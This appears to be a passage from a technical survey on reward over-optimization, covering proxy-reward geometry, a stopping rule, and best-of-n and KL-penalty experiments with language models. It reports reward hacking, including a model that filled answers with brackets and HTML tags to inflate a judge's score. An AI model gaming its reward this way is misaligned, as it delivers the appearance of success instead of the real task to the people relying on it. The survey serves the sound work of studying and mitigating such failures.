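The explanation assumes steepest ascent with Euclidean distance. The experiments use MCE and Boltzmann policies instead, because exact steepest ascent takes too much computation except in very small examples. The researchers expect most training methods to follow roughly similar paths.

An MCE policy gives every action some probability whenever α is above zero, so it never touches a boundary, and its path curves where steepest ascent would turn sharply. The MCE path is also a form of steepest ascent, but it measures distance with KL divergence, and the choice of distance can change the result substantially.

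In the ten-action task, the uniform policy gives each action probability 0.1. Steepest ascent takes the same amount of probability from each of the five duds at every step, so they reach zero together. By then each good action has probability 0.167 and the exploit has 0.333, so true reward has risen from 0.4 to 0.667. On the MCE path, softmax multiplies probabilities instead, so the duds shrink gradually and never reach zero, while the exploit grows from the start. True reward on this path peaks at only 0.472.

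Both paths end with the exploit and a true reward of 0, so the Goodhart drop is 0.67 on one path and 0.47 on the other, even though the task, rewards and starting policy are the same. The difference is smaller for the vacuum robot, where true reward peaks at 2.85 for steepest ascent and about 2.65 for MCE. The geometry explains why true reward can start to fall on either path, but the path of steepest ascent doesn't predict how high the peak will be for an agent that trains differently.

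### When to stop

A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. The stopping rule uses only this bound and quantities the designer can calculate from the proxy.

Consider one step of training, which moves the occupancy measure by a vector Δη. Let φ be the angle between this movement and the projected proxy, whose length is ‖MR₁‖, where M stands for the projection. The gain in proxy return is

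ΔJ₁ = ‖Δη‖ · ‖MR₁‖ · cos φ

A true reward within θ of the proxy can be at most φ + θ away from the movement. The movement lowers a reward when the angle between them is greater than 90°. So some candidate for the true reward falls exactly when φ + θ is greater than 90°, or equivalently when cos φ is less than sin θ. Substituting the expression for the gain turns this into the stopping rule. The agent should stop before the first step for which

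ΔJ₁ / ‖Δη‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in occupancy falls below a fixed threshold, which is higher when the designer trusts the proxy less. The threshold is zero at θ = 0, so the agent can optimize fully, while at θ = 90° the agent may move only in the exact direction of the proxy.

For the robot, ‖MR₁‖ is 2.97 and sin 36° is 0.59, so the threshold is 1.75. Steepest ascent gains 2.97 units of proxy return per unit of distance inside the triangle, but only 0.71 along its side, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the ascent where the path turns onto the side, which is also where true return peaks.

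The rule also works on the MCE path, because the argument above applies to any two policies, regardless of the path between them. In the ten-action task, with a θ of 60.5° and small steps, the rule stops the MCE agent at β = 0.805, again exactly at the peak. The first stopping point is guaranteed to be the right one only under steepest ascent, or at least on a path where the gain per unit keeps shrinking. On other paths the agent may stop sooner than necessary, but no candidate reward will have fallen.

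The inequality above follows the paper's Corollary 1. The pseudocode in both the preprint and the published version reverses it, so the agent continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. The gain from the robot's first step is well above the threshold, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would return the uniform policy without any training.

According to Corollary 1, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst case on the whole path. This does not follow just from some candidate falling at every later step, because the one that falls might have been doing well while the worst-off candidate keeps improving.

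### The price of a guarantee

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. Given the theorem, this mainly confirms that the calculations were correct, especially since the rule appears to have been applied using the exact angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer would not have. The amount of true reward lost by using the rule is more informative. The table shows this loss as a percentage for MCE policies, and the Boltzmann figures are within about two percentage points.

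| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworlds | 29% | 21% |
| Gridworlds with a free path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

The rule caused almost no loss in at least half of the random MDPs. In the cliff environment it usually caused a large loss, which exceeded 71% in a quarter of the runs. Some runs gained from stopping, by as much as 62% in the gridworlds with a free path.

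The stopping rule often caused a larger loss than the drop it prevented. Among runs with a drop, a linear fit estimates the average loss from stopping early as 39% minus 1.86 times the size of the drop. By this estimate, stopping early helps on average only when the drop is larger than about 21% of the range, and most drops were much smaller. The fit explains only 23% of the variance, so individual runs can differ greatly from the average.

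The rule was exact for the robot and the ten actions because both problems have only two dimensions that matter. In a plane, only two directions are 36° from the proxy, and the true reward was the one that would fall after the bend. In many dimensions there are infinitely many such directions, and the rule has to stop before the reward falls in any of them. The paper notes that almost all candidate rewards would keep rising just past the stopping point.

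A rough calculation shows how cautious the stopping rule is. Suppose the polytope has 784 dimensions, as the paper's formula gives for a 14 × 14 grid with five actions, and the true reward is equally likely to lie in any direction 60° from the proxy. The rule stops as soon as the movement is more than 30° from the proxy. Yet even at 80°, the movement has only about a 0.2% probability of lowering the true reward, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A designer who treats the true reward as random would continue for much longer. The rule is meant for designers who can't assume that, or who consider any fall in true reward unacceptable.

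Stopping early also leaves the agent with a partly random policy. At the stopping point, the robot sweeps 42.5% of the time and tips 57.5%. One reader pointed out that this unpredictability could be a problem in itself, and that individual runs can go badly even when the expected return is good.

### Other ways to use the angle

Karwowski and colleagues propose two alternatives to stopping. One replaces the proxy with an objective that accounts for the worst case. It rewards the part of the occupancy measure that points along the proxy and penalizes the perpendicular part in proportion to tan θ. Maximizing this objective finds the policy with the best worst case anywhere in the polytope, instead of the best point along one training path.

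The other alternative is to improve the proxy during training. The agent trains until the rule would stop it, then requests a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, perhaps from expensive human judgments. According to the paper, if the bounds shrink to zero, this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests. It is more attractive than stopping for good because it requires human effort only when the remaining uncertainty matters, but the paper reports no experiments with it.

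All these methods require the occupancy measure, which is easy to calculate for a small grid and hard for a large task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against the worst-case reward. It estimates a ratio of occupancies from data by training a discriminator, a model that learns to tell two sets of data apart. It then uses the ratio to construct the worst-case reward and updates the policy on that reward. The convergence guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated ratio. This approach makes worst-case training more practical, but it differs from the stopping rule and doesn't test whether drops are as common elsewhere as they were in the small MDPs.

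### Objections from readers

When Karwowski and colleagues presented their work on the forum LessWrong, the most prominent objection, which a later comment credits to the researcher John Wentworth, was that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. He argued that maximizing a proxy does little harm if the proxy is nearly right everywhere, and that the serious failures come from proxies that work in familiar circumstances but break down completely in new ones. One of his examples is a British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. He argued that assuming the true reward is within some angle of the proxy rules out these failures from the start.

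A coauthor replied that the angle weights all states and actions equally, rather than by how often people currently encounter them. By this measure, the snake bounty and the goal behind it may always have been far apart, and only looked close because nobody was farming snakes yet. The coauthor accepted that this makes the true angle hard to estimate, and said the results would mainly help people design training schemes that keep checking it.

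The reply defends the theorem, but a designer still has to supply the angle θ, and underestimating it by a few degrees can lose all the true reward. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions. The proxy and true rewards are both 0 for 500 of them and both 1 for 499. The last action is an exploit with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The angle between the rewards is 7°. On the MCE path, true reward rises to 0.92 near β = 3.1 and then falls to 0. The stopping rule halts the agent at the peak if it uses the exact angle, but never stops it if it uses a bound of 3.5°.

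A designer who compares the two rewards on 100 randomly chosen actions has a 90% chance of missing the exploit, and would then estimate the angle as zero. So a small angle doesn't rule out a total failure at full pressure, and the usual way to estimate the angle is likely to miss the actions that cause one. Wentworth's objection is therefore right about the method in practice, even though the theorem is correct.

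Another reader found the equal weighting strange, since real agents visit only a small fraction of possible states. The author answered that the weighting follows from the mathematics and reflects a requirement that the rewards agree broadly. But equal weighting also makes the angle depend on how the designer divides up states and actions, as the copied exploit showed.

One commenter objected that uniformly random reward functions are "an extremely dubious assumption", because two random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes a fall look typical. Mixing the two rewards partly addresses this by producing proxies at a range of distances from the true reward. The rewards in a pair are also somewhat alike even before mixing, because both usually favor ending the episode.

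The mixtures are also unrepresentative because their errors are bounded and spread evenly over the states, whereas a designer's proxy might be accurate nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places that an agent can seek out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the tail of the error determines whether optimization does real harm, and rewards drawn from short intervals have no heavy tail. They also suggest that the harmful version of Goodhart's law could apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in, but none of these small environments allow for that. The 19.3% rate therefore describes only one way of generating tasks, and the rate for proxies that people actually write or train could be higher or lower.

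One reader predicted that the stopping rule would be too cautious to be useful. In his example, an agent in a Mario video game earns points for moving right. Early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits initially rises along with the proxy. Later, Mario learns to jump over the pit and that reward falls. To avoid reducing it, the agent would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can exclude a reward so opposed to the proxy, but admitted that how to obtain the bound is a big open question. The experiments support both views. The median loss was close to zero in the random MDPs but 44% in the cliff environment, which most resembles Mario's pit.

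The commenter who doubted the random rewards also doubted that the results carry over to language models, because training one is probably very unlike steepest ascent through a polytope of occupancy measures. The reply to his comment addressed another of his points but not this one. In the ten-action task, changing only how the agent measures distance moved the peak from 0.67 to 0.47, which gives some reason to agree with him. The guarantee against a drop doesn't depend on the path, so it would still hold for a language model. But to use it, a designer would need the occupancy measure over every text the model might write and a reliable bound on the angle between its reward model and what people want.

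## Experiments with language models and other large policies

Researchers can compute each policy almost exactly in small environments. A language model has far too many possible outputs for that, so they approximate the softmax policy by training a network, or by drawing several responses and keeping one. They also measure optimization pressure from a different zero point, the model they started with.

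### Why text needs a different zero point

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The state and action fully determine the next state, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is finished, so one can treat a complete response y as a single choice.

As before, an entropy bonus on that choice is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, apart from a constant. If the designer replaces the uniform policy with the model as it was before reward training, π_ref, the objective becomes J₁(π) − αD(π‖π_ref), and its solution is

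π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R₁(y)/α)

Many papers write β for the penalty weight. Here the weight is α, and β is still 1/α.

The uniform policy is useless as a zero point for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e¹⁰⁸² possible responses of 100 tokens. Suppose e²⁰⁰ of them are fluent, and each earns one more unit of reward than gibberish. A softmax agent that starts from the uniform policy writes fluently half the time only when β reaches 882. At much lower β, it writes almost nothing but gibberish, which a reward model trained on readable text scores unreliably.

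The number of possible responses also rules out exact sampling. The correct probability for the next token depends on the average of exp(R₁/α) over every way the reference model might finish the response, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of these continuations grows exponentially with length.

### KL divergence as the horizontal axis

Later experiments followed the design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the true reward. They labeled pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the starting model.

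They fitted a simple formula to each method. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at four times the KL of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it takes about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Larger proxy models had higher peaks.

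The square root has a natural explanation. For a softmax policy at low pressure, true reward rises by about β times the covariance of the two rewards, while KL grows like ½β² times the variance of the proxy. Eliminating β gives

gain in true reward ≈ √(2·KL) · ρ · σ₀

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true reward. A plot against √KL therefore starts as a straight line, and its slope shows how good the proxy is for the model's ordinary responses. It gives no information about where the line will bend.

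Gold score depended on the KL reached and not on the penalty weight, which supports KL as the better measure of optimization pressure, although a heavier penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL. Later experiments weakened the case for KL by finding training methods that reach different gold scores at the same KL.

### Best-of-n as a scale of pressure

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. Let u be a response's percentile among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1 by proxy score. The percentile of the winner has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), and because the average of log u is −1/n, this comes to

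log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This is an upper bound when several responses can tie or the model has only a few possible responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits the bound to Beirami and colleagues. By this formula, the best of 2 is 0.19 nats from the reference, the best of 100 is 3.6 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

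Unlike α, n does not depend on the units of reward, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. This also means that a tiny scoring error near the top of the ranking can do as much damage as a large one. Wahi gives a numerical example with five possible outputs. The most common output has a reference probability of 0.5, a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0.90. The best output has a true reward of 0.90 and a proxy reward of 0.85. The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.309. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.165 nats from the reference policy and earns 0.179, while a softmax policy at the same KL earns 0.217. Best-of-2 loses about 40% more true reward because it always picks the higher proxy score, while softmax barely distinguishes between 0.85 and 0.90.

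In another version of the example, the proxy overrates rare outputs instead. True reward then rises before it falls, and the two methods have similar peaks, 0.666 for softmax and 0.680 for best-of-n.

The direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance. Wahi gives a case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy that moves 0.280 nats can make that output less likely, while a policy that moves only 0.013 nats can raise its probability from 0.33 to 0.40. KL still limits the damage, since the gap between expected proxy and true reward can change by at most M√(KL/2), where M is the range of the proxy's errors. But once KL reaches 2 nats, as it does with best-of-20, this bound equals M and gives no protection.

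### The hacking threshold

The hacking threshold, beyond which true reward declines, can come surprisingly early. Suppose true reward equals the proxy percentile, except that the top share ε of responses are exploits with a true reward of 0. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹

which peaks near n = 1/√ε. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, the threshold is at about 100 samples, where expected true reward is 0.98. At 10,000 samples it is 0.37.

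Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases, provided two conditions hold. First, the ratio of a response's probability under a higher setting to its probability under a lower one must increase with the response's proxy score. Second, the effect of a small increase in the setting must also increase with that score. Best-of-n and softmax both satisfy these conditions.

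The theorem fails for best-of-n, as it did for softmax in the task with the rare fourth type of action. If true reward is 1 + sin(log(−log u)), the expected true reward of best-of-n is a sine wave in log n. It switches between rising and falling near n = 3.6, 82 and 1,905, and continues to switch as n grows. The proof relies on a theorem about averaging a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with the setting. The conclusion holds for both methods if true reward rises with the proxy percentile up to some point and falls beyond it.

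The paper also sorts proxies into four regimes, using only the slope of true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. In one regime, called reward grokking, true reward falls first and then improves. For best-of-n, however, the initial change in true reward depends on every percentile. If true reward rises over the bottom 5% of responses and falls over the rest, it should improve at first according to the paper's table, but best-of-2 is already worse than a single sample.

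Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune to find the threshold in practice. It uses a calibration set with both proxy and true scores to solve for the setting where the slope of true reward is zero. They apply it to best-of-n; soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks among them by softmax; and Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible KL for its expected proxy score, so it is a substitute for the softmax policy that takes little compute.

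The paper converts the scores to percentiles, which makes them uniform. This does not affect best-of-n, but a softmax over percentiles is a different policy from a softmax over rewards. If the original scores have a long upper tail, ordinary KL-penalized training produces a policy that favors the extremes more strongly than the percentile version does. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates KL-penalized training only when that training also uses percentiles.

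In the first experiment, Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, wrote 60,000 summaries for a single prompt. The researchers set the true reward equal to the proxy for most responses, but for the top few percent they made it fall as the proxy rose. When the two disagreed on only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. This experiment cannot test whether curves generally turn only once, because the researchers gave true reward a single peak.

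A second experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward, and proxies with 44 million parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased, and tuning avoided the fall. With others, any pressure lowered the true reward, so the best setting was zero. HedgeTune can only find these settings if the designer has true scores to calibrate with.

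### Separating the model's temperature from the reward's weight

A designer can also sharpen or flatten the reference model itself. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* studies policies of the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^τ exp(βR₁(y))

The paper writes α for the exponent τ. Ordinary KL-penalized training has τ = 1. At τ = 0 the reference becomes uniform, and as τ grows the policy concentrates on the most likely response under the reference model.

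If a designer combines a KL penalty of weight a with an entropy bonus of weight b, the optimal policy has exponent τ = a/(a + b) on the reference policy and weight β = 1/(a + b) on the reward. Increasing the entropy bonus therefore lowers the weight on the reward and flattens the reference. Without the KL penalty, τ = 0, so the policy at β = 0 is uniform over text.

The paper's first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. Each question has at most five answers, so the researchers could compute the policy exactly. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, answered 63.4% correctly when it sampled from its own probabilities and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The policy gained these 2.7 points without using a proxy, but it still moved away from the reference policy, and measuring optimization pressure by KL divergence would count that movement.

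The researchers then added an artificial proxy of varying accuracy and tuned τ and β on 200 questions. With an accurate proxy, the best τ was close to 0, because the policy could follow the proxy. With a mediocre proxy, the best τ was larger. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, which is roughly chance, the best β was negative, since a proxy that is reliably wrong helps rule out answers. If β could not be negative and τ stayed at 1, then below that accuracy the best policy was the reference model.

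A second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers, and the method scored them with a weighted sum of all four models' log-probabilities, using weights tuned on 200 problems. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining 1,119 problems. The last column shows the accuracy from always choosing the candidate with the highest score.

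| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Tuned weights, sampling | Tuned weights, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing among many candidate answers. Tuning the weights adds at most 3.4 points over the strongest best-of-n baseline, and it adds nothing when the strongest model generates the answers.

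### The same theoretical optimum, different results

The softmax formula is only a prediction about training, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it fails. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Some runs kept a KL penalty toward the initial model, while others reset the penalty's reference to the current model at regular intervals. In theory, i rounds of training with resets and penalty weight α have the same optimum as a single run with weight α/i, so lowering the weight should work as well as resetting.

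On a plot of gold score against KL from the initial model, no penalty weight matched the resets. Pythia-1B beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets also raised the win rate for Pythia-2.8B (from 68.5% to 76.4%) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (from 54.1% to 70.2%), but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% with the penalty and 82.0% with resets).

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharpness of the optimum. An optimum is sharp when a small change to the network's parameters greatly changes its proxy return. If true reward varies smoothly, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. They found that within each round, sharpness and the proxy's error declined together once the reward had leveled off. A simpler possibility is that the runs with a low penalty had not come as close to their optimum, since resets also use many more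 training steps. On either explanation, the penalty weight alone did not determine the result.

They then dropped the KL penalty and penalized sharpness directly by adding the squared length of the gradient to the training objective. The table compares this method, gradient regularization, with the alternatives for Qwen2.5 models. The figures for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, are win rates against reference responses, and those for GSM8K are accuracies. In the judge rows, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer scored each response.

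| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

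Limiting optimization pressure is useful only to the extent that the proxy reward is wrong. When the judge supplied the reward, training without a KL penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy almost to zero. The smaller model filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's score rose as it did so. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. When the reward came from fixed rules, which are hard to fool, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points and did not improve the larger model's.

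Held-out performance can also fall for reasons other than a flawed proxy. On MATH, a harder set of problems scored by fixed rules, unregularized training improved accuracy at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen in four of the five difficulty groups, including a drop from 39.0% to 37.6% in the second hardest. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking in which the model concentrates on easy questions. But the rules reward correct answers, so the decline could equally be due to ordinary overfitting or unstable training.

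The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe text. The method also does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could even steer training toward such a region.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is the loss of almost all variety in a model's outputs during reward training. If the reference is uniform, entropy can only fall as β rises, but with any other reference it can rise first. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and a better answer 10% of the time, and the proxy reward is 1 unit higher for the better answer. Entropy rises from 0.33 nats to 0.69 at β ≈ 2.2, where the answers are equally likely, and then falls toward zero. The KL divergence from the reference rises throughout. Entropy alone is therefore a poor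 measure of optimization pressure for a language model.

Collapse has become a practical concern in the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. As Ackermann and colleagues note, several recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the KL penalty when rules could check the answers. Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that entropy in such runs fell steeply early on, and that test performance R followed entropy H closely:

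R = −a·exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted to each model. On this curve, performance gains come at the cost of entropy, and when entropy runs out, performance stops at b − a. Cui and colleagues also varied the weight of an entropy bonus. Small weights hardly affected entropy and a large one made it explode. An intermediate weight kept entropy steady but did not improve test performance. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy, and performance got worse. The curve describes training on a fairly reliable reward, so it has no Goodhart drop. It does show that preserving entropy for its own sake need not help.

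Image models show the same tension. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a small diffusion model whose reward was high in several separate clusters of outputs. The model barely improved its reward with a large KL weight and collapsed onto part of the high-reward region with a small one. The softmax formula does not predict such a collapse between clusters with equal rewards, because it keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference at every α. A collapse between equally good outputs therefore indicates that training has missed the optimum for its KL weight.

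The formula also limits what a designer can gain by changing α. If two outputs are equally good but the reference policy makes one a thousand times rarer, the optimal policy does too, at any optimization pressure. He and colleagues address this by periodically updating the reference and by giving extra credit to good outputs that differ from the rest. They also apply the KL penalty only to outputs whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores from other reward models. They found that penalizing about 10% of outputs was enough to prevent reward hacking. Outputs from the same model then receive different penalties, so no single α describes the run.

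### Measuring movement by occupancy

KL divergence can stay small even when training makes a very rare output much more likely. If training raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08 nats. The χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, is about 100.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses χ² to measure the change in a policy's occupancy. It builds on work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as a true return below that of the reference policy. If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the improvement in true return is at least

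r·J₁ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − J₁²)

This is the worst-case objective of Karwowski and colleagues, except that the angles are measured with each state and action weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the rewards, J₁ is the part of the movement that points along the proxy, and √(χ² − J₁²) is the part at right angles to it. Because of the weighting, a designer can estimate r from ordinary behavior. In the ten-action task, where the reference policy is uniform, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.072 at β = 0.805. The actual gain is the same because the true reward in that task is the worst case.

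The guarantee covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows. If the new policy does something the reference never does, χ² is infinite and the worst case has no limit. A sample of ordinary behavior can also miss rare but serious errors, as with the angle θ.

The experiments tested policies trained on this objective in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, in a small gridworld, and in language-model training. The language-model experiment used a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, and competitive true returns. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising, because the policies were trained for it. The evaluation excluded runs in which a policy did something the reference policy never did, and reported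 the frequency of such behavior separately. This keeps the worst case finite, but it leaves out the behavior that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Part of the gain came from better occupancy estimates. Training the earlier method's discriminator for longer produced policies that spent much less time in unfamiliar states and had better worst-case returns. An error in measuring how far a policy has moved can therefore cause over-optimization even when the penalty has the right weight.

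### When the true reward is also a model

In most of these experiments, the true reward is the score of another model, called the gold reward model. This makes it easy to plot a whole curve, but the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so the measured error includes only the proxy's failure to reproduce them. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy can learn the same preference, and both scores will rise as responses get worse for readers. The gold model can also misjudge text unlike its training data, in which case part of a measured drop in its score may be spurious. In the AlpacaFarm experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training and also judged the final win rates, so its biases affect both.

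Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model to measure performance, so the collapse in accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9% on GSM8K is strong evidence of a Goodhart drop. But the results give only one accuracy for the KL penalty at each model size, rather than a curve over many values of α, so they don't show how much optimization pressure could be applied before accuracy began to fall.

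## Estimating how hard an agent optimizes from its behavior

An auditor may have only a record of a finished agent's behavior. The auditor can estimate optimization pressure from this record by finding the coefficient at which an MCE or Boltzmann-rational policy best predicts the agent's choices. This works if the auditor has a candidate reward. If the reward is also unknown, every coefficient fits the same behavior.

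### Fitting β to observed choices

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that gives the observed choices the highest probability. For a single choice, as before, the slope in β of an action's log-probability is its proxy reward minus the softmax policy's average. Over a whole record, the slopes therefore add up to zero at the β where

expected proxy reward under softmax = average proxy reward in the record

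For the ten-action task, the observer can use the earlier table to look up β from the agent's average proxy reward. An average of 1.10 gives a fitted β of 1. The log-likelihood is concave in β, so it has only one peak.

MacDermott and colleagues show that the same rule holds for MCE policies over many decisions, with return in place of reward. For Boltzmann-rational policies, the observer matches the average Q* of the chosen actions in the states the agent visited. The same behavior can therefore yield different values of β under the two definitions. In the Left/Right task, an agent that goes Right half the time and then picks the better reward 73% of the time has a β of 1 under the Boltzmann definition and 1.17 under MCE.

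The estimate is most precise when the agent's choices vary. With n independent choices, the standard error is about 1/√(n·Var(R₁)), where the variance is taken over the agent's own choices. After 100 choices at β = 0.805, the standard error is 0.14. At β = 5 it is about 0.6, and there is a 7% chance that the agent takes the exploit all 100 times, which makes the best-fitting β infinite. Behavior alone can therefore show that optimization pressure is high, but estimating its size precisely takes a very long record.

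The observer also has to know how far ahead the agent looks. A Boltzmann vacuum robot with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.6 docks about 2% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 calculates that docking reduces the robot's discounted return by 30 units instead of 6, and so infers a β of only 0.12 from the same behavior.

### When the reward is unknown

As with the rescaled proxy, we can infer only the product of β and the reward's scale from behavior. If an agent picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, A could be worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 units more than B with β = 1, or 22 units more with β = 0.1.

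The ambiguity goes beyond scale. According to Belomestny and colleagues, the rewards that fit an MCE policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

where f can be any function of the state. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, which never changes the policy, and the first term simply gives rare actions a low reward. The observer can choose any α and construct a reward to go with it. So every policy that gives each action some probability is a perfect MCE policy for some reward at every level of pressure. Belomestny and colleagues take α as known and use least squares to choose one reward from the set. They say that this selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

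β can even be negative. Softmax with reward −R and β = −1 is the same policy as softmax with reward R and β = 1, so behavior cannot distinguish an agent that pursues a reward from one that reliably fails at pursuing the opposite. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner with a preference for simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions when it infers the reward and the model of behavior from the same data. They also note that watching an agent in several environments can narrow down the reward. It doesn't help with the coefficient, because the scale of the reward stays ambiguous in every environment.

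### When the model of behavior is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a coefficient and infers the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the assumed model of behavior is wrong. They call a model robust to a given error if an observer who relies on the model and has unlimited data still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. The strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

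Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann and MCE models are robust only to a wrong coefficient (β for Boltzmann, α for MCE). This error is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward. For the same reason, an observer whose coefficient is off by a factor of 100 cannot detect the error from the data.

The models differ more under the looser standard. The Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. For example, an ε-greedy agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action. In the ten-action task, it would take good actions and duds equally often, so a Boltzmann observer would wrongly infer that they are worth the same. But the observer would still identify the exploit as the action with the highest proxy reward.

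An MCE observer can be wrong even about which action is best, because the model attributes some choices to a preference for randomness. Suppose an agent can go Left, which ends the task, or Right, which leads to a second choice between two equal rewards. Right is better, and the agent chooses it 55% of the time. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that Right is better. An MCE observer who assumes α = 1 adds an entropy bonus of log 2 ≈ 0.69 to Right's value because of the second choice. The agent's behavior implies a total advantage for Right of only log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so this observer wrongly concludes that Left earns 0.49 more reward.

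An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no protection against error, because every action the agent takes counts as one of the best. Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three, followed by MCE and then assumed optimality. None of the three is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the rule for how actions change the state.

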